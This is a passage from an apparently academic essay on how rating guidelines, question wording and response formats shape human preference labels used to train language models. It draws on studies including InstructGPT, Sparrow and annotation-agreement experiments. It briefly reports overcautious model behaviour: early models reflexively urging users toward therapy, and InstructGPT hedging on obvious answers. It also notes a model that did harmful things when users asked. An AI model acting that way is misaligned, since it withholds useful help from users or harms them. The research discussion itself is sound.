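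Lambert's instructions gave raters strong discretion, but within limits. They asked raters to say which answer they would rather receive, so a rater who clicked at random or guessed at popular taste was not following them. Raters also had to look out for unfinished sentences and for answers that promised to do a task without doing it. Otherwise, they could prefer an answer for any reason they liked. Anthropic's 2022 workers, who could interpret "harmful" for themselves, were closer to the sergeant who may take anyone. The raters who compared research reports on four criteria without set weights also had strong discretion, but only over how to weigh the criteria.

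It is harder to say whether OpenAI's contractors had strong discretion. An instruction to use one's best judgment does not by itself confer it, since a lieutenant could give the same instruction to someone choosing the most experienced soldiers, who would still have a standard to meet. A contractor could have strong discretion over one pair of answers but not the next. If one answer was more likely to harm the user, OpenAI's standard applied and the contractor could get the comparison wrong. If the answers were equally safe and no instruction or shared purpose favoured either, the contractor was not bound by any standard OpenAI had set.

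### Precise rules and broad standards

Guideline writers can choose how much to leave open. Legal theorists often call a precise instruction a rule and a broad one, such as a duty to take reasonable care, a standard. Hart's chapter describes the drawbacks of each. A rule is predictable, but its writer settles future cases "in the dark", before knowing what they will look like. A standard lets someone decide each case once the facts are known, but people may learn only afterwards that they failed to meet it.

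Suppose a developer requires any answer that mentions a symptom to advise the user to see a doctor. Raters can apply this rule in seconds, but they must mark down a good answer to someone who asks how to spell "diarrhoea" if it leaves out the advice. A standard such as "be suitably cautious about health" lets them accept that answer, but each comparison takes more thought, and a rater may learn what "suitably" means only after a reviewer rejects a week's work.

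Hart thought that precise rules work best where one feature nearly always outweighs everything else. Legislators can ban killing and list a few exceptions, because so little outweighs a death. A ban on instructions for making nerve gas is probably similar, but a rule against frightening a sick person too much is not. Precise rules also suit matters where any fixed answer will do, such as which side of the road to drive on. For example, Lambert's raters all had to record a near tie as 4 if they leaned towards the first answer and 5 if they leaned towards the second, although the numbers themselves were arbitrary.

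Legislatures sometimes set a standard, such as a "fair rate" for a service, and leave a specialist agency to turn it into rules. OpenAI's researchers did something like the agency's job when they settled edge cases in a chat room. Each ruling replaces some of the raters' discretion with a decision by the developer. But rulings take staff time, which is hard to justify for a case that will never recur.

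Vagueness can also help the people who write the text. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) note in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that lawmakers who disagree may all vote for an ambiguous statute because each expects their own reading to prevail. Departments in a company could likewise agree on the word "harmless" without agreeing on what it means, and so pass their disagreement on to the raters.

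### One sentence, revised twice

Lambert's definition of "helpful" shows what redrafting can achieve. The four replies to the tired user were an alarming answer, a soothing answer, a gentle referral and an answer that asked questions. An instruction to choose the answer the rater personally finds more useful does not determine which reply should win in any of the six possible pairs.

Suppose the developer changes the guideline to "Choose the answer that would do the user more good. An answer that diagnoses the user, or says the user is healthy, loses to one that does neither." The rater's own taste no longer counts, and the soothing answer now loses to both the referral and the questions. The three pairs that include the alarming answer now depend on whether mentioning depression, diabetes and a brain tumour counts as a diagnosis, a question the old wording didn't raise. The revision doesn't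 affect the choice between the referral and the questions.

The developer then adds: "Naming an illness as a possibility is not a diagnosis. But naming a life-threatening illness that the message gives no reason to suspect is an equally serious fault." One sentence about tiredness and poor concentration gives little reason to suspect a brain tumour, so most raters would now put the alarming answer below the referral and the questions. Four of the six pairs are now settled. Without the sentence about life-threatening illness, the alarming answer would have beaten the soothing one. Now both have an equally serious fault, and the rater has to decide whether a needless fright or false comfort is worse for the user.

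Read literally, the new wording also faults some good answers. Another user writes that they are always tired and are afraid of having a brain tumour, as their aunt did. A good answer might explain that tiredness alone is rarely a sign of a tumour, but it would break the rule by naming a life-threatening illness that the message gives little reason to suspect. Like Fuller's truck, the answer falls within the words of the rule but outside its purpose. A rater who remembers that the rule exists to prevent needless fright will let the answer pass, but one who worries about failing a quality check may not.

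The choice between the referral and the questions is still undecided after both rounds. A third revision could put questions first, but that would be a bad rule for a user with chest pain.

### Whether redrafting can remove the doubt

A defender of the instrument view can accept all this and reply that it hardly matters. Two short revisions settled four of the six pairs. With enough work, undecided cases might become rare, and the developer could discard the rest. Waismann's argument doesn't answer this reply, because it shows only that some possible case will escape any definition. It gives no reason to think that raters meet such cases often. Hart himself held that rules work smoothly over the great mass of ordinary cases.

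Hart's point about unsettled aims is a better answer, because conflicts between honesty and comfort, or between helpfulness and caution, arise in ordinary messages and not just in strange cases like the giant cat. Doubtful cases could also be rare overall but still make up much of a human rater's work if AI models take over the easy comparisons.

He and colleagues tested how far redrafting can go, using language models as the readers instead of human raters. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, and drew 5,000 test conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs. They wanted to know how much "reasonable interpreters", meaning readers who each follow a defensible method, would disagree about whether an answer complied with a rule. For a conversation $s$, they measured this disagreement as entropy:

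$$D(s) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of interpreters who reach judgment $y$, which is either yes or no. Entropy is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenter among twelve gives about 0.41.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model in a panel of five open-weight models dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. For the rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85% of them. Some of this disagreement may have arisen more because the rules didn't apply to the conversation than because they were ambiguous. For example, an answer that fixes a user's spreadsheet expresses no desire, but the models still had to judge whether it complied with that rule.

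He and his colleagues tried two remedies. One was to leave the wording alone and tell all five models to read it in the same way. They wrote twelve such instructions: one for a narrow reading that keeps to the text, one for a broad reading guided by purpose, and ten based on traditional canons of legal interpretation. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was usually lower with an instruction than without one. But for the rule about humanity's benefit, only one instruction removed more disagreements than it caused. Hart had warned that canons could reduce uncertainty but never eliminate it, because they are general rules that need interpreting themselves.

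He et al. also argue, mistakenly, that allowing fewer methods of reading cannot increase entropy. If eleven of twelve methods give the same reading, and a developer keeps only one of those eleven and the one that disagrees, entropy rises from 0.41 bits to 1 bit.

Their other remedy was to rewrite the rules. This time a single model played all twelve interpreters by following each reading instruction in turn, and a smaller model proposed new wordings for the five rules that divided them most. In one version of the method, the smaller model produced ten candidates per round and the researchers' program kept the one with the least disagreement. In another, reinforcement learning rewarded the smaller model for wordings that brought agreement and stayed close to the original. The best revisions did very well on the 5,000 test conversations:

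| Original requirement, shortened | Revised requirement, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
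| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions range from 72% to 95%, but in three cases the revision also changed the rule from requiring something to prohibiting something. Readers could disagree about whether a soup recipe meets a rule to oppose torture, but it clearly meets a rule not to promote torture. The revision removes the doubt by requiring less, and a developer that wanted its model to speak out against torture would lose that requirement.

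The two rules about risks to humanity are more puzzling, because "prioritise actions that reduce" seems to settle nothing that "minimise" left open. The judging model may have begun to give almost every answer the same verdict, which would bring entropy close to zero whether or not the verdict was right. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. They asked seven people to check the revisions for changes in meaning, and most of the checkers accepted the five in the table. Other revisions failed, including one of the rule on long-term risks that required every answer to include a safety-promoting "song or rhyme".

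The scores also depend heavily on who reads the rules. A rule about recognising universal equality was one of the five most stable when one model read it in twelve ways, but one of the two most disputed when five models read it. The ban on medical advice was also very stable, which is encouraging for the tired user, though perhaps few of the conversations concerned medicine. The model that judged the candidate wordings also judged the final test, so the new versions may suit that model better than other readers. Experiments with human raters are a more direct test.

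He and colleagues define the ideal set of rules as one that keeps disagreement low even in the worst case, but their experiments minimised average disagreement. That average can fall almost to zero while the cases that interested Waismann and Hart remain just as undecided.

### Recording reasons

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, doubts that any list of principles could be complete enough. The argument draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, and especially on Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that people work out what a text requires partly by applying it to the situation in front of them. On this view, each preference label requires interpretation, because the rater must read the message, decide which principles matter and settle any conflict between them. Adding principles gives the rater more to interpret.

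Razeghi overstates the role of annotators in concluding that they "hold the real decision-making power" when principles conflict or give no guidance. Razeghi also says that the deciding judgment may enter through instructions, tie-breaking rules or aggregation, which the developer normally controls. A developer makes such a judgment when it discards every pair on which its raters disagree.

Even if raters agreed about every pair they saw, the model would still have to apply the principles to new answers. Raters compare answers collected in advance, but a deployed model writes its own and may ask a question where both labelled answers gave advice. Razeghi proves that an audit of fixed answers can misstate the model's failure rate, by an amount that depends on how much the model's own answers differ from the audited ones.

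Razeghi suggests that raters and AI systems record why they put one principle above another, as judges do in written opinions. This would help apply Dworkin's test, since no one can tell from a label alone whether a rater misapplied a standard or had none to apply. Later raters could also treat the recorded decisions as precedents.

Precedents also leave doubts. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch how it should be done. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, or whether the hat may go under the seat. A rater who learns that a colleague preferred the gentle referral to the alarming answer cannot tell whether the colleague chose it for its kindness or its accuracy. A note that the other answer was "too alarming" would help, but the rater would still have to judge how much alarm is too much in the next case.

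## Testing whether guidelines change labels

If raters only carry out the developer's judgment, different guidelines should produce different labels. Researchers can check this by giving similar raters different guidelines for the same items.

### Detailed criteria for hateful posts

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines that set out those criteria. The third made the same judgment using only a short definition.

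| What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement, while the short definition removed none. A gap as large as the one the detailed guidelines produced would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Raters who had only the definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as those giving their personal views, so they probably relied on personal views too.

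This is strong evidence for the instrument view. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with. The guidelines also didn't just lead everyone to call almost every post harmless, because kappa would then have been close to zero.

But the task was much narrower than comparing two answers from a language model. Raters applied one definition to each tweet and chose between two labels. Someone comparing replies to the tired user has to weigh accuracy against reassurance, and guidelines could define both words perfectly without establishing which matters more.

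Raters can agree with one another without agreeing with whoever wrote the guidelines. Suppose a developer bans answers that diagnose the user but means to allow answers that mention possible illnesses. If twenty raters all think naming any illness counts as a diagnosis, they will agree perfectly and all misapply the rule. Röttger and colleagues measured only how often raters agreed with one another. They also accept that gaps in guidelines will always leave raters "no choice but to apply their personal judgement" to some items.

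### Judging facts and judging violations

Labels can also change when the rule and the facts stay the same but the question changes. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they had 20 people judge each of 2,000 images or comments in each of two conditions.

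In one condition, participants never saw the rule. They recorded which of the three features were present, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant found any of them. In the other, participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

The two procedures should give the same result, but participants who judged violations directly found fewer. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two procedures produced significantly different labels for 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments.

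Some of this gap could come from careless mistakes. One wrong tick is enough to record a violation, so a participant who wrongly ticks each feature 5% of the time would record violations for about 14% of acceptable items. However, a difference that small would rarely be statistically significant with 20 people per condition, so careless mistakes can't explain the result for meals. The gap remained when the researchers told the fact-finding participants the purpose of the features, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. It also made no difference whether participants judged the violation before or after the facts, or whether the question was about compliance instead of violation.

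Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Wrongly finding a violation could harm someone, whereas a mistake about sugar only misdescribes a lunch. This is some evidence against the instrument view, because participants added a leniency that none of the codes mentioned. But the leniency was consistent enough for a developer to anticipate, and the developer can choose whether to ask about facts or violations.

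Models trained on the fact-based labels also classified more things as violations than people who judged violations directly. Training on these labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% random errors to the training labels.

OpenAI faced a similar choice of question with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors whether a model's response was potentially harmful. They dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the response contained violent content. If a developer combined the answers to these narrower questions to judge harm, its judgment might be harsher than the one the same contractors would have given directly.

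Balagopalan and colleagues regard even Röttger's question about criteria as factual, since raters judge whether a post fits a definition rather than whether it breaks a platform's rules. Raters who have to judge violations might therefore agree less than the raters in that experiment did.

### Effects the writer did not intend

Guidelines can also change labels in ways nobody intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Crowdworkers wrote the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples for a dataset shared one word pattern, and that pattern appeared in 60.5% of the questions the workers wrote. In one task about the duration of events, all three examples contained "how long", as did 87.6% of the workers' questions.

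The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because some of these patterns are common in English. In one dataset, 14.3% of the examples contained a phrase like "what is", but about 40% of the questions did. A small experiment by Parmar and colleagues is more convincing. They asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For the other task, "what is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without.

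These people were writing questions rather than judging answers, so the effect on raters could be smaller. But if a gentle referral is preferred in every worked example about health, raters may learn to favour referrals even when a user only wants to know what a word on a prescription means. Such a label would reflect neither the developer's judgment nor the rater's. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of examples.

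OpenAI may have run into a related problem with a written instruction. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty), and the finished model, InstructGPT, sometimes hedged when the answer was fairly obvious. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately, and listed possibilities from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it.

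Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible because it led contractors to reward hedging, and the reward model learned to do the same. This is a guess without a second model trained on labels collected without the instruction. If it is right, the contractors followed the guidelines and OpenAI still got hedging it did not want.

### What revision achieves

Researchers often revise guidelines after seeing where raters disagree, and agreement can rise steeply. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had three student volunteers label 156 tweets about covid and immigration to find those that left part of their argument unstated. The students labelled the tweets in four sets and met after each set to discuss them. On the first set, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance,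 was 0.018, hardly better than guessing. From the second set on, the students had to write out each tweet's premises and conclusion. Before the third, Pastor and Oostdijk revised the guidelines to specify which implied claims counted as controversial, and alpha reached 0.454.

The revisions may explain only part of the rise. Each set contained different tweets, and no comparison group kept using the old guidelines, so practice and discussion could also have contributed. The students also helped write the rules, because Pastor and Oostdijk had asked them to come up with their own categories. Since the guidelines partly reflected the students' own judgment, the result isn't good evidence that raters will submit to someone else's judgment.

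Alpha then fell to 0.310 on the fourth set. Pastor and Oostdijk link the fall to the first student, whose work was erratic, and left that student out of the final labelling. But the first and third students agreed well on that set, with a kappa of 0.746, so much of the disagreement must have involved the second student. Five raters later applied the finished guidelines to 1,482 tweets and reached an alpha of 0.516.

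Agreement built up over several rounds can also drop sharply when a new person joins. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) had three experienced raters look for stigma in news articles and Reddit posts. Their agreement was 0.62 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure. For the next round, the researchers replaced one rater and added an explicit rule to separate texts that display stigma from texts that merely discuss it, and AC1 fell to 0.22.

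The two raters who stayed gave the same label to 68.3% of texts before the change and 69.3% after it, so the new rule seems to have had little effect on their agreement. Even with the new rule, the newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used different texts, but it suggests that experienced raters may agree partly because of a shared history that the written guidelines don't convey.

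Baes and colleagues tested a version of the rule more cleanly on AI models by giving them the same 470 texts with and without it. The rule clearly changed the models' labels. All four became less likely to label a text as stigmatising, so they raised fewer false alarms but also missed more real cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified 54% of the stigmatising texts without the rule and 36% with it, although its overall accuracy rose from 73% to 78%.

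Even carefully revised guidelines can leave a lot of disagreement. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, used professional raters for seven tasks. For each task, ten raters tried the guidelines on about 50 items, and the researchers answered their questions and revised the guidelines. Five raters then labelled each of 1,500 items. Agreement (kappa) was 0.84 for sorting billing cases into 31 categories, but only 0.39 for a medical privacy judgment with two possible labels.

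Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of the tasks rather than to unclear rules. That conclusion relies heavily on a trial with only 50 items. An ambiguity that affects 1% of items has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a trial that size.

People who help write guidelines can disagree about them too. For the survey *Who Annotates in NLP?*, a team of 12, including some of the survey's authors, recorded how research papers described their raters, in categories such as pay and training. Even after pilot rounds and long group discussions, agreement (alpha) was only 0.585 before the team resolved its disagreements. Guideline writers may not share a single intention for raters to carry out.

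### Faults in published guidelines

Many guidelines have more basic problems. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) examined 227 guidelines for judging computer-generated text, taken from papers at three leading conferences between 2020 and 2022. Trained student reviewers found at least one fault in 77.09% of them, most often ambiguous definitions and rating scales without clear criteria. Only 29.84% of the papers that used human evaluation had published their guidelines, so the rate across the field could be higher or lower.

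Ruan and colleagues counted faults in the text of guidelines, not bad labels. Some of these faults, such as not mentioning privacy, might not affect labels at all. Whether something is a fault can also depend on what the labels are for. One guideline they criticise says that the better of two image captions is "your subjective judgement" and gives only loose criteria. If the labels were meant to show people's tastes, a stricter definition would have defeated the purpose. Lambert's instruction to choose whichever answer the rater personally finds more useful would probably fail the same review, although it deliberately gives raters that freedom.

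In Röttger's experiment, giving raters a short definition worked no better than asking for their personal feelings. A developer that wants raters to apply its policy but supplies only a short definition may therefore be collecting their opinions without realising it.

### Comparing guideline versions with gold labels

OpenAI came close to running a useful experiment when it told its contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data but not in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that any other order during training would have required difficult design decisions, which they preferred to postpone. Consistent with the training instruction, the model usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. But the contractors applied the two instructions to different prompts, so we can't tell from their labels how much the change of instruction altered their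 choices.

A developer could test whether guidelines change labels by having raters judge the same answers under different guidelines. It might use 200 pairs of answers to health questions, excluding any pairs that the guidelines use as worked examples. Before any rater saw the pairs, the guideline writers would label each one independently of each other. Their choice would become the gold label for every pair they agreed on. The developer should analyse the remaining pairs separately, because it would have no settled view on them for raters to carry out.

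The developer would then recruit new raters, who don't remember earlier rulings, and assign each of them at random to one of three versions:

- a bare question about which answer the rater prefers
- the full guidelines
- the full guidelines with one priority reversed, so that, for example, avoiding needless fright comes before completeness instead of after it

The reversed version needs its own gold labels. Pay, training time and the layout of the screen should be the same for everyone. For version $v$, agreement with the gold labels is

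$$A_v=\frac{1}{RN}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\ell_{ij}=g_i^{v}\big]$$

where $R$ is the number of raters, $N$ is the number of pairs with gold labels, $\ell_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s label for pair $i$, and $g_i^{v}$ is the gold label for that pair. The bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose raters with the full guidelines match the gold labels 85% of the time, and raters who see only the question match them 80% of the time. The guidelines then added only five points of agreement, and the rest came not from obedience but from tastes that the raters and the developer already shared.

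The reversed version is a harder test. On pairs where the reversal changes the gold label, raters who carry out the developer's judgment should change their choices too. If raters match the gold labels on these pairs 85% of the time under the original order but only 55% under the reversed one, the guidelines have changed many choices, but raters have followed the reversed order much less reliably, presumably because of their own preferences.

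The test needs enough raters, and extra labels from the same few people are a poor substitute. If raters' individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two groups of 20 has a standard error of $10\sqrt{2/20}\approx 3.2$ points, so a five-point gap could easily arise by chance. With about 63 raters in each group, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gap.

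The developer should also check how often raters agree with each other. If they agree with each other but not with the gold labels, they share a reading of the guidelines, or a taste, that the writers don't. The developer should then look at the pairs on which the writers disagreed. If raters choose the same answers on those pairs whichever version of the guidelines they receive, the guidelines probably didn't determine their choices.

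## Choosing the format in which raters answer

Guidelines tell raters how to judge, but the developer also has to decide what raters record. A rater might choose between two answers, score each one, or work through a list of yes-or-no questions. The format affects who weighs one value against another. Raters who record only which answer is better have to weigh accuracy against reassurance themselves, but if they score the two separately, the developer can weigh them with a formula.

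### What each format leaves to the rater

| Format | What the rater decides | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| One choice between two answers | Which qualities matter, and how much | Which answers to show |
| Ranking of several answers | The same, for every pair at once | Which answers to show |
| Separate scores | How good the answer is on each quality | Which qualities to score, and their weights |
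| One question per rule | Whether the answer breaks the rule | The rules, and the penalty for breaking them |
| Rubric checklist | Whether the answer meets each criterion | Who writes the criteria, and how the points add up |
| Written reasons | The verdict, and how to explain it | Whether to use the reasons |
| Citation of a guideline | Which guideline applies | Which label follows from it |

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision about format. Developers commonly train on rankings. Raters may also mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers often keep only which answer won. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so a rater who finds two answers equally good still has to pick one.

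Ranking forces raters to be consistent. Comparing four answers in pairs takes six choices, which can come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these form a ranking. In the other 40, the preferences are circular. For example, a rater might prefer the gentle referral to the questions, the questions to the alarming answer, and the alarming answer to the referral. A ranking prevents this, but raters still decide for themselves how to weigh the answers' strengths and weaknesses.

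### The tired user in three formats

Suppose a rater compares the two replies to the tired user, the alarming one that lists possible illnesses and the soothing one that says the user is healthy. If the rater makes one overall choice and picks the alarming reply, they have decided that accuracy matters more than reassurance in this case.

Now suppose the rater scores both qualities from 1 to 5. The alarming reply gets 4 for accuracy and 1 for reassurance, and the soothing reply gets 2 and 5. The developer combines the scores:

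$$S = wa + (1-w)c$$

Here $a$ is the score for accuracy, $c$ is the score for reassurance, and $w$ is the weight on accuracy, between 0 and 1. The alarming reply gets $1+3w$ and the soothing reply gets $5-3w$, so the alarming reply wins only if $w$ is more than two thirds. Since the rater's scores stay the same whatever $w$ is, the developer decides which reply wins by choosing $w$.

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with points for each. An expert might write this one:

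| Criterion | Points | Alarming reply | Soothing reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises the user to see a doctor | 5 | Yes | No |
| Does not claim that the user is healthy | 4 | Yes | No |
| Names no serious illness without good reason | 3 | No | Yes |
| Keeps a calm tone | 2 | No | Yes |
| Suggests something that may help today | 2 | No | Yes |

The alarming reply wins by nine points to seven. If every criterion were worth one point, the soothing reply would win by three to two. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) warns that equal weights let several minor criteria outweigh an essential one, and that overlapping criteria reward the same quality repeatedly. In this example, a reply that loses points for mentioning a brain tumour will probably also lose points for its tone. The expert therefore influences the result just by deciding how many criteria to write about each quality.

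Separate scores also require raters to judge each quality independently, which can be difficult. The scoring instructions for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a method for training models on images as well as text, told raters to ignore safety completely when they scored helpfulness. But telling a sick person that they are healthy is unhelpful largely because it is unsafe, so a rater who follows the instruction has to guess how much to lower that reply's helpfulness score.

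There are still good reasons to rate qualities separately. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) use an AI judge in *FIGS* to score conversations on whether a model's judgments follow the evidence and whether it properly acknowledges the user's feelings. They point out that if a test measured only the first, a model that stopped giving in to users but became cold and dismissive would seem to have improved. A test can report both scores and let readers weigh them, but reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, so somebody has to set the weights.

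A developer can even weigh helpfulness against harmlessness through its choice of training prompts. Bai and colleagues collected data on the two separately, and many of their early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. How readily the model sent unhappy users to a professional thus depended on the developer's mix of prompts as well as on the raters' labels.

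### Scores and choices from the same people

If scoring replies and choosing between them captured the same judgment, a rater's scores would predict their choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each item was a conversation with two possible replies. The raters were 33 students on a graduate computer science course. Each item had two raters, who judged it in both formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format, they scored single replies from 1 to 5 for quality, which the instructions deliberately left undefined. In the other, they chose one of the two replies or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large.

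The students agreed with one another about equally well whether they gave scores or made comparisons, although earlier researchers had argued that comparisons are more reliable. Weighted kappa, which gives small disagreements less weight than large ones, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons.

The two formats did not always produce the same labels, however. Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each student's scores into a choice and compared it with the choice the student had made directly. The two were identical 60% of the time, while direct choices by two different students were identical 59% of the time. Changing the format therefore changed the label about as often as changing the rater did, although it caused fewer reversals (12% against 19%). In the remaining mismatches, one of the two labels was a tie.

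The formats also produced different lists of ambiguous items, those on which two students differed by at least three points. The overlap between the lists was 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no shared items) to 1 (identical lists). Two unrelated lists of about the same size would have had an overlap of about 0.11. A developer that discards ambiguous items would therefore discard different ones depending on the format.

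Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. Their data don't fully support this. With only two students per item, a large disagreement can be due to chance. Nobody judged the same items twice in the same format, so some of the difference between formats may be inconsistency that would have appeared even if the format had stayed the same.

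*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports a similar problem when the scale stayed the same. Annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs, and the two formats produced inconsistent orderings on 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that people attend to different qualities when they see a second answer. For example, the alarming reply might seem thorough by itself but harsh next to the gentle referral.

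### Changing what raters see and what the question asks

In tasks with many steps, developers who use the Bradley-Terry formula have to make an assumption about what people are scoring. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's choices fit that assumption.

The participants compared short routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. One common assumption is that people prefer the route that collects more points. Another is that they prefer the route with less regret, meaning that its decisions are closer to the best ones available. The two can conflict. A winning lottery ticket pays more than a losing one, but buying either was a bad decision. All participants learned the point values first, so the researchers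 could calculate which route people should prefer under each assumption.

In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the screen showed either each route's points or its regret. Participants' choices moved clearly towards whichever number was displayed, although nobody told them to use it. In another, the researchers trained ten people to judge by points and ten by regret, and both groups' choices moved in the intended direction. Other participants had the same training and then judged routes in a new game, but only the training on points carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.

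The last method changed only the question. A comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people. Both new questions moved choices slightly in the intended direction, but only the one about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to favour a third assumption significantly moved choices towards regret instead.

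These results support the instrument view because they show that a developer can change how people express their values without trying to change the values. The results may not apply directly to chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training concerns single replies, where the assumptions they tested make little difference. There is also no agreed number of points for honesty or reassurance, so a developer could show raters the correct trade-off only if it had already decided on one.

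The wording of the question could still affect which reply raters choose for the tired user. They might favour the alarming reply if asked which is better for the user's health, and the soothing one if asked which the user would rather receive. If the developer asks only which reply is better, each rater can decide which of those questions to answer.

### One question for each rule

Glaese and colleagues tested whether asking Sparrow's raters about one rule at a time helped. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make an earlier model misbehave, and two raters judged each conversation on every specific rule and on a general rule against harmful statements. Agreement (alpha) on whether the model had broken any specific harm rule was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59), compared with 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) on the general rule. In a separate task, agreement among raters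 choosing the best of three replies was 0.44.

Narrower questions therefore made answers more consistent, but raters still had to interpret the rules. Agreement was low on the rule against microaggressions, for example. The rules were also incomplete, since at least 19 of 566 conversations in which people looked for harm in general contained a kind of harm that no specific rule covered.

OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off when it replaced InstructGPT's "potentially harmful" question with narrower ones, which it described as proxies for harm. One of its yes-or-no questions was still whether a response gave harmful advice. In the case of the tired user, raters answering it would have to do much of the speculating that OpenAI had wanted to avoid.

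With separate questions, the developer has to combine the answers. Leaving out penalties for length and bad formatting, Sparrow's reward in training was

$$R = \tilde R_{\text{pref}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde R_{\text{rule}_i}$$

where $\tilde R_{\text{pref}}$ is the predicted preference for a reply, $\tilde R_{\text{rule}_i}$ is its predicted compliance with rule $i$, and $n$ is the number of rules. The tilde means that the researchers had put the scores on a common scale. Every rule has the same weight, so the ban on medical advice counts for as much as the ban on needless repetition.

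When Sparrow chose among several finished replies, it used another formula, which multiplied the rule scores together and took the $n$th root. Suppose a reply has a 1% chance of complying with the medical rule and is certain to comply with 22 others. Averaging gives 0.96, while the multiplying formula gives 0.82. With the same rater labels, the penalty for the medical advice is about four times as large under the second formula.

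Training made Sparrow better at resisting attempts to make it break most of its rules, but not the one on medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that they had less data for some rules. Another is that many raters who chose between replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly preferred replies that broke them. Splitting the work between two groups of raters can make one group's labels conflict with the other's.

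### Recording the guideline

Raters who write down their reasons give the developer more information, but free text is hard to compare. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) propose that raters record only which guideline applies. The researchers then convert each guideline into a label. Raters never see the labels, and the researchers can later reuse the data with a different set of labels.

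Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on 200 sentences from news articles. One pair of raters labelled each sentence as subjective or objective in the usual way, and another pair chose from 12 guidelines. The results for the two batches of 100 sentences were:

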